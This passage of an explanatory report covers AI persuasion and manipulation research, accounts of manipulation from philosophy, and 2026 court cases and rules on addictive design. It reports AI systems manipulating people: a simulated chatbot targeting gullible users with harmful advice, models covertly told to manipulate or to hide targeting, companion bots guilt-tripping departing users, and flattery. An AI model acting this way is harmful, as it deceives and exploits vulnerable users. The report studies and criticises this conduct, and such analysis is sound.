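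Most of these trials fitted messages to people's age, politics, personality or stated opinions. Manipulative personalisation instead means fitting manipulative content or tactics to someone's known or inferred weaknesses. In simulation, a chatbot learned to identify gullible users and give harmful advice only to them. A small average gain from knowing someone's age and party is weak evidence about what a system could do if it knew that they were lonely, in debt or trying to give up gambling. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an experiment that could settle this question.

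### What raised persuasion more

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several other things in the same trial. The table shows how much each one added.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
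| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version | 3.50 |

The reward model worked like the filter on Chai's companion app, but it picked the reply, from at least 12 drafts, that it predicted would change the person's opinion most. The effect such a system learns to have on people depends on what the score measures, which may not be apparent from the method or the finished text.

The instruction to use facts was more persuasive than the other seven prompts, including those based on storytelling and moral appeals. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. This encouragingly suggests that people respond to evidence, but claims tended to be less accurate when the AI was more persuasive. With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

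The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. The newer version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People can hardly check claims at that rate, so an exchange can have the form of an argument without giving them a real chance to examine it.

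### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these trials, researchers assigned people to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

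Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. This explains only part of the gap between the effects of the stealth and open conversations. The secret instructions increased the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received a message because of the instructions, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot also wrote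 less about basic income in stealth conversations, where sentences on the subject came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in open ones.

Even this restrained campaign made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, each by a little over 0.1 standard deviations. Their use did not fall detectably, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, which left little room for a drop.

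This suggests that a persuader has fewer opportunities to act than a system that exploits reward, because it has to wait for its subject to come up, while a feed chooses what to show next every few seconds. A company that slants its chatbot may also lose users, and its own figures would eventually show that loss, whereas making the product harder to put down would appear in the same figures as a success.

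### Manipulative tactics and their results

Most studies of persuasive language models measure only whether people changed their minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies have almost never measured the psychological process behind the change. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both the model's tactics and their results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They distinguish process harm, an attempt to get round someone's reasoning that wrongs the person even if it fails, from outcome harm, which occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

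In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards slanted towards one option. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In some conversations it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in the others it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

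For the policy conversations, a language model searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly in their effects on people's beliefs, signatures or donations.

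The instructions to manipulate had more effect in the other two subjects. They strengthened more people's existing preferences between investments and reversed more people's choices of supplement. On most outcomes, though, the two versions did not reliably differ, so counting a model's manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict how many people it will sway.

Some of the tactics might have backfired. People changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. But these are correlations, and Gemini may have tried guilt on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

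Simulated users gave a very different result. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models talked to GPT-4o, which played a person with particular weaknesses. More manipulation correlated strongly with less resistance (about −0.89), and emotional blackmail showed the strongest link of any tactic. But GPT-4o also scored both the manipulation and the resistance, so its impression of a conversation could have influenced both scores. The correlation also uses averages over 200 conversations each, which hide most of the variation between individuals. If a model were trained to manipulate such simulated users, its best tactic might put real people off.

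### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sets out the main accounts and their difficulties.

Massimo Renzo defends a version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason. He argues that manipulators use people's ability to act on reasons, but interfere with it so that people respond badly to the reasons they have. A guilt trip fits this well, since it works only on someone who cares about doing the right thing. Renzo's version avoids two problems with other versions. If bypassing reason means leaving no role for deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging don't count as manipulation, because their targets can still think about what is happening. If it means any influence that does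 not work by giving reasons, then dressing smartly for an interview does count. It is still unclear which reasons matter, as what is good for a person may differ from what is moral or what they want.

Noggle's account treats manipulation as a form of trickery that includes more than lies. Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards. An obvious objection is that some manipulation involves no trick. For example, a teenager can nag a parent for a new phone without giving the parent any false beliefs.

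Noggle replied in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by causing mistakes. Pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement, as the parent does by buying the phone to get some peace. Philosophers may not accept that all manipulative pressure works this way, but the idea fits engagement-optimised products. In the two-part model of the user, the overrun at the end of a session is the same kind of mistake.

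Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion. In one of their examples, a patient who isn't convinced about a drug takes it anyway because refusing would upset the doctor. This account doesn't easily explain Shakespeare's Iago, who ruins Othello by planting false suspicions, without pressuring him. Most of its supporters reply that pressure is only one form of manipulation. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain what the forms have in common.

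Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, define it as hidden influence. People are not aware of how it affects them and could not easily find out, which makes it easier to exploit weaknesses in how they decide. One objection is that guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging can be manipulative even though they are hard to miss. A possible reply is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, because people examine an influence less closely when they mistake its purpose. This reply accounts for false friends like Iago, but not for a teenager whose purpose is obvious.

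Several of these accounts depend on what the manipulator intends or believes, which makes them hard to apply to software. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's definition as the most significant of this type. Michael Klenk's account is easier to apply. He describes manipulators as careless about whether their method reveals any reasons to the person they influence. A company that trains a feed on clicks and never checks why people click would fit that description, even if it had no wish to mislead anyone.

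Every feed has to put something first, but that does not excuse every way of steering users. Defenders of ranked feeds might say that some steering is unavoidable, just as defenders of nudges point out that a cafeteria manager must put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the defence of nudges by saying that a passenger on a crowded train who cannot avoid bumping into people is still not excused for deliberately shoving a rival for a job out of the door.

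### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot is instructed to win support for a flood barrier. It has information that a user has a new baby, and it accurately tells them how quickly water would reach their street. The user can check the claim, which is relevant to their decision. The hidden-influence account counts the message as manipulative if the user cannot tell that the chatbot chose this fact because of the baby. On Noggle's account, whether the message is manipulative depends on whether the user's fear fits the danger. If such a flood is likely only once in a thousand years and the chatbot leaves that out, it may have manipulated the user with a true sentence. If one is likely within ten years, fear is a reasonable response. A helpful test is whether the chatbot would have mentioned the same fact if it had been instructed only to help the user decide.

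A song that someone plays to cheer themselves up is an easier case to judge. It doesn't lead them into a mistake, pressure them or hide anything important, so it counts as manipulation only on the loosest version of the bypassing account.

A feed that rewards people unpredictably can exploit them without deceiving them. A user may know that most posts are dull and that the next one might be good. They believe nothing false, and nobody threatens to penalise them for leaving. Whether the influence is hidden depends on what they understand about the ranking, and explaining the ranking might not help them stop. Noggle's later account handles this case best, because its test is whether the user is acting against their own judgement. On that account, the same feed could manipulate someone who meant to go to bed but not someone who is happily passing the time. This distinction matters because many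 people in the 2020 phone experiment were content with how much they used their phones.

When a companion chatbot says it will miss the user, the user can hardly check the claim. The message may trick people into believing that the chatbot has feelings, or into feeling more guilt than the situation deserves. It also pressures them to stay by making leaving unpleasant. Only the reason the company's product sends the message might be hidden. A user who treats the relationship as fiction could enjoy the line as they would in a play, but disbelief may not protect everyone, since some people seem to stay out of politeness.

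### Claims, disclosure and defences

An argument contains claims that other people can check. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model check 466,769 of them, and Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could catch a slanted chatbot by giving it the same prompts over time. But a feed can exploit someone even when all its posts are true and harmless. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the posts, and would have to study when people stopped using the feed and whether they had wanted to stop earlier.

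The evidence does not show that disclosure defeats manipulation while leaving honest argument unaffected. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, and found no significant change in the effect. Disclosing a bank's interest did not protect people from a chatbot that promoted a worse fund. In the study that used heart rate, disclosure was associated with lower ratings of persuasiveness, but Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that people's opinions moved less. Persuaders may still prefer secrecy. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, the researchers told GPT-4 to keep readers from realising that it was targeting them, because voters disapprove of the practice.

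A good argument should still persuade people after they learn who made it, because a true claim stays true whoever makes it. A feed's rewards may also keep working after people learn about them, because someone who knows that the rewards are unpredictable still can't predict the next post. This is a reason to doubt that a warning label would do much, but the experiments on ranked feeds and companion chatbots did not test one.

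Persuasion usually tries to change behaviour by changing a belief, and some of the effect is lost between the two. In DeepMind's experiments, conversations with Gemini changed people's views of policies and made them more likely to sign a petition, but did not significantly change how many donated. The conversations also changed which supplements people preferred, without significantly affecting what they did about them. In the investment experiments, both beliefs and willingness to stake money changed. Exploiting a reward response can change behaviour without changing a belief. Most people in the 2020 phone experiment set limits on their own use, which suggests that they already thought they used their phones too much but had kept doing it.

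The defences differ for the same reason. Someone facing a one-sided argument can look for the other side, check a few claims or ask who is paying for it. None of this helps a person who already agrees that they should stop scrolling. They do better with obstacles that work even when their judgement fails, such as a time limit set the day before or a short wait before the app opens. Those obstacles would be little use against a false claim about an investment, because it can cause harm in a single conversation.

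Flattery combines argument with exploiting a response. When a chatbot tells someone that their business plan is brilliant, it makes a claim that they could check with a competent friend. The praise also feels good, which makes them less inclined to check and more inclined to ask the chatbot again. Fact-checking could show that the claim is wrong, and a time limit could shorten the conversation, but the user has to want one of them first.

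## Courts and regulators on addictive and manipulative design

A company that earns money from people's attention has little reason to impose time limits or pauses on its users. In 2026, American juries, judges and state governments pushed Meta to adopt them, and the trials made public some of what its staff had written about rewards and compulsive use. European, Californian and Chinese rules address the same problem with bans and design requirements.

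### Two verdicts in two days

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. On 24 March 2026, a jury decided that the company had broken the state's law against unfair practices. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The figure therefore measures how many teenagers Meta misled, not how many were addicted.

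The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of the total ($4.2 million) and YouTube for the rest ($1.8 million), according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). These sums are small for companies of their size, but the case was the first of more than 20 test trials that could shape thousands of similar lawsuits. TikTok and Snap had settled with KGM before the trial.

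In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July.

In August, after a second phase of the New Mexico case held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community that a court can order someone to remedy. He ordered the company to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (Volack and Zahn, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*). With the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million. Fortune (2026) compares that with an annual profit of about $60 billion.

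Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order sets no deadline for these changes and that Meta said it would appeal.

### The Meta settlement

The largest case began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, with four states presenting their claims to a jury. It ended in its second week, when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates that the payments in the agreement could total up to $17.2 billion over ten years. About $5 billion of that depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar obligations.

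The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways round the controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. She still entered the judgment on 26 August, the day she received it, so the settlement is binding. Its main design terms for users under 18 are as follows.

| Feature | Required setting |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined |
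| Pauses | At 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, plus a notice after any 15 minutes without a break |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days |
| Likes | Counts hidden, on their own posts and other people's |
| Feed | An option to make a chronological feed the default |
| Autoplay | An option to turn it off |

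A supervising parent can loosen the time limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. Message notifications can still arrive during school. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all accept comparable terms, the limit falls to an hour per app and the night block expands to 10 p.m.–7 a.m.

Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 for most of the other product changes. It is therefore too early to judge their effects.

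Making the limits a default is probably the most important part. Instagram already had a "Take a Break" feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that, at the trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting the feature in public although very few teenagers used it. A limit that applies unless a parent removes it will reach many more people.

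However, the settlement barely changes how Meta ranks content. Within the two-hour limit, Meta can still show teenagers whatever its models predict they will engage with, unless they or a parent pick the chronological feed. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, makes this criticism in PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. He compares the limit to allowing two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, and expects some teenagers to put down the phone still craving more.

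A time limit is also imprecise, because it applies equally to minutes people enjoy and minutes they regret. In the 2020 phone experiment, adults chose their own limits, and many did not want to use their phones less. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The company has a reason to stress this, because it would like its rivals to face the same limits, but it may well be right.

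Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. The data could show whether the pauses end sessions, but would be more useful if Meta also asked the teenagers whether they had wanted to stop.

### What Meta's staff wrote about reward

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites two slides from an internal Meta presentation of May 2020. On one, staff wrote that "Approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens", and that likes, comments, follows and notifications keep teens coming back. The other had arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and from fewer sessions to less time spent. Meta's staff described likes as rewards the year before Lindström and colleagues published their experiment on posting for likes.

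The company also measured unwanted effects. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app late at night, at times likely to displace sleep for most people. In research from June 2023, the youngest users reported the most interference with their lives.

An expert witness, Damon McCoy, testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs". A dark pattern is a design that steers people into acting against their interests. McCoy was interpreting the company's records, so his testimony is weaker evidence than the slides.

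One set of documents shows that in June 2019, Meta found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults making inappropriate contact with children, were teenagers. Béjar explained that a product built to connect people with their interests will do so even when the interest is little girls. This finding doesn't concern children's reward responses, but it shows how an engagement-driven recommender can serve a purpose that nobody at the company wanted while doing what its objective rewards.

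These exhibits are good evidence that Meta understood the incentive and knew that some teenagers' use was excessive. They do not show that Meta trained a system to find and exploit each teenager's weaknesses, or how much of the late-night use came from ranking. The court's findings also do not make clear how staff established the link between notifications and time spent. The 18.3% figure comes from a defence exhibit, and a company trying to fix the problem would also need to measure it.

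### What a verdict does not establish

A civil court decides whether a defendant is legally responsible, usually on the balance of probabilities. A jury can properly do this without answering the questions scientists ask about an effect, such as how large it is, whom it affects and whether it would appear again in another group.

In New Mexico, the judge found that problematic social media use is a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. The supporting evidence included trends, such as a 16% rise in persistent sadness or hopelessness among high-school students from 2013 to 2023 and an increase in the adolescent suicide rate. The judge accepted that genes, family, neighbourhoods and wider social conditions also affect mental health. Trends like these cannot separate the effect of Instagram from the effects of other changes over the same period.

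The court also relied on a 2023 advisory in which the US Surgeon General wrote that maximising engagement "has the potential to encourage excessive use". A second advisory, from 2026, reported that students who use social media frequently have worse cardiovascular health and poorer diets, but this is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

The legal test was less demanding than a scientific one. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that Meta's platforms did not have to be the only cause of the crisis. The judge found that Meta contributed substantially, comparing it to one polluting factory among several.

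The Los Angeles verdict concerns one woman, so we cannot infer the effect on an average user from it. Equally, studies that find almost no average effect do not contradict a jury's finding of serious harm to one person. Suppose a feature lowers the wellbeing of 2 teenagers in 100 by 20 points and raises that of the other 98 by 0.4 points. The average change is −0.008 points, which no study would detect, yet both of the harmed teenagers might deserve compensation.

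Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish that they are true. In June, Gonzalez Rogers had found real factual disputes over whether Meta deceived the public and whether its design was harmful, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The settlement prevented the trial that was supposed to resolve those disputes. It does not end lawsuits by individuals or school districts, so other juries may still hear the evidence. By May 2026 there were more than 1,200 school-district cases, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*.

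### Is it addiction?

Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who runs an addiction clinic at Stanford, testified in New Mexico that doctors are seeing "an explosion" of people with addictions to digital media. Researchers who agree with her point out that compulsive social media use can share the main features of other addictions. Some people lose control of their use, feel something like withdrawal when they stop, and carry on despite harm.

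Other researchers reply that much of the evidence relies on self-reports and that important findings have not been replicated. They add that many heavy users function well unless they already had other problems. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describes both positions in a newsletter quoted by Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). She thinks that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but that it is the wrong word for the vast majority, including most children.

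Nesi's position seems right on the evidence so far. Lembke has seen the severe cases, but clinical cases don't establish how common the problem is, and more people may seek treatment partly because they have heard that social media addiction exists. Meta's 18.3% figure is based on behaviours associated with problematic use, a much lower standard than a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues' economic definition, habit plus a failure of self-control, sets an even lower standard that would also include much snacking.

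Mike Masnick of Techdirt uses Nesi's view to attack the verdicts, but Nesi argues that using the word "addiction" narrowly strengthens the case for holding platforms to account, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from the product's design to the individual's diagnosis. A company can also exploit people who are far from addicted, such as someone who loses half an hour of sleep most nights to a feed they meant to close.

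### Design claims and content claims

Section 230, an American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Masnick argues that this distinction between features and content doesn't hold up. If Instagram kept all its features but showed only videos of paint drying, he reasons, nobody would get hooked, so the harm must come from the content. The legal scholar Eric Goldman likewise calls the line between design and the publication of other people's content "illusory".

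The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting content to hold anyone's attention, but not that design has no effect. A fairer test keeps the content the same and changes how people reach it. The One Sec experiment did roughly this, and a short wait made people open the same apps much less often, so design can affect behaviour even when the content stays the same.

Masnick's objection is much stronger against ranking. A ranking algorithm changes which posts people see, so a complaint that it shows teenagers too many gripping videos is partly a complaint about those videos. Newspapers make a similar choice when they decide what goes on the front page. The settlement mostly restricts time, notifications and like counts, where the objection is weakest, although the parties may have had other reasons for that.

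*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) includes the criticism that some of the settlement's terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. A state might therefore not be able to force TikTok to accept terms that Meta could agree to voluntarily.

### Chatbots in court

Section 230 is less help to chatbot companies, because their own models generate the replies. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida also declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself had sued the company over his relationship with one of its characters. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided what the chatbot had contributed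 to his death.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported the next month that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of its users' chats. They had good reason to object, because what lonely people confided to a companion is close to ideal material for manipulative personalisation. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will go with the platform, except data from the accounts of under-18s.

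States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026 and eight more states in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The states could win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, without showing that training on users' approval, as in the GPT-4o update, caused any of the chatbot's replies.

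### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system only if all of the following hold:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
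2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision.

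The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to a feed ranked by predicted engagement and to a hypothetical music generator trained on listening time, both used by adults.

| Element | Feed | Music generator |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Impaired informed decision | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Different decision | Likely for some use | Possible |
| Significant harm | Possible for heavy users | Unlikely |

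The word "purposefully" in the Act is an obstacle, because a feed can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The Act's preamble says that a company need not intend the harm, and the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. A regulator would still have to identify the technique, and showing that a feed ranks posts by predicted replies may not be enough.

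The second element is harder to meet because the Act protects informed decisions, and someone who keeps scrolling through a feed they know is worthless already has the information they need. A chatbot that hides a failed booking or praises a dangerous plan fits the ban much better, because it deceives people about something that matters to their choice.

Significant harm would also be hard to prove. The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so months of lost sleep might count, but a regulator would need to show that the system caused it. The case against the music generator is weaker at nearly every step, because listeners know they are hearing music, usually chose it for pleasure, and rarely suffer serious harm.

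Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, including those due to age. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards to make them play compulsively. A feed or music generator that did the same to children could also be banned if the harm were serious enough. Adults who are merely gullible or lonely are not obviously covered. The simulated chatbot that gave harmful advice only to gullible users might therefore fall outside this ban, and a regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulation instead.

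### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act suits feeds better. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission only has to show that the platform failed to deal properly with the risk, not that a particular person made a bad decision. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

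The most direct case about rewards involved TikTok, which in 2024 offered people in France and Spain points for watching videos. They could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings over the risk of addiction, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's main app breached the Digital Services Act through infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender.

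The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta on addictive design on 10 July 2026, and PPC Land reports that it named infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. In April, it had issued separate findings that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and a company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

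The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law meant to cover dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties under it for some time.

### Rules for companion chatbots

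California's Senate Bill 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest they take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

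An earlier version of the bill would have barred operators from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining text would not stop a chatbot from pleading with a user who says goodbye, or from promising "one more thing", as long as it discloses that it is a machine.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 address the problem more directly. They would forbid providers from designing products with the goal of creating dependence or replacing human company. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and bar emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. An inspector could test compliance with the rule on leaving by sending a chatbot a few hundred goodbye messages, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The ban on designing for dependence is harder to enforce, because a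 company can train a chatbot to increase return visits without stating that dependence is its goal.
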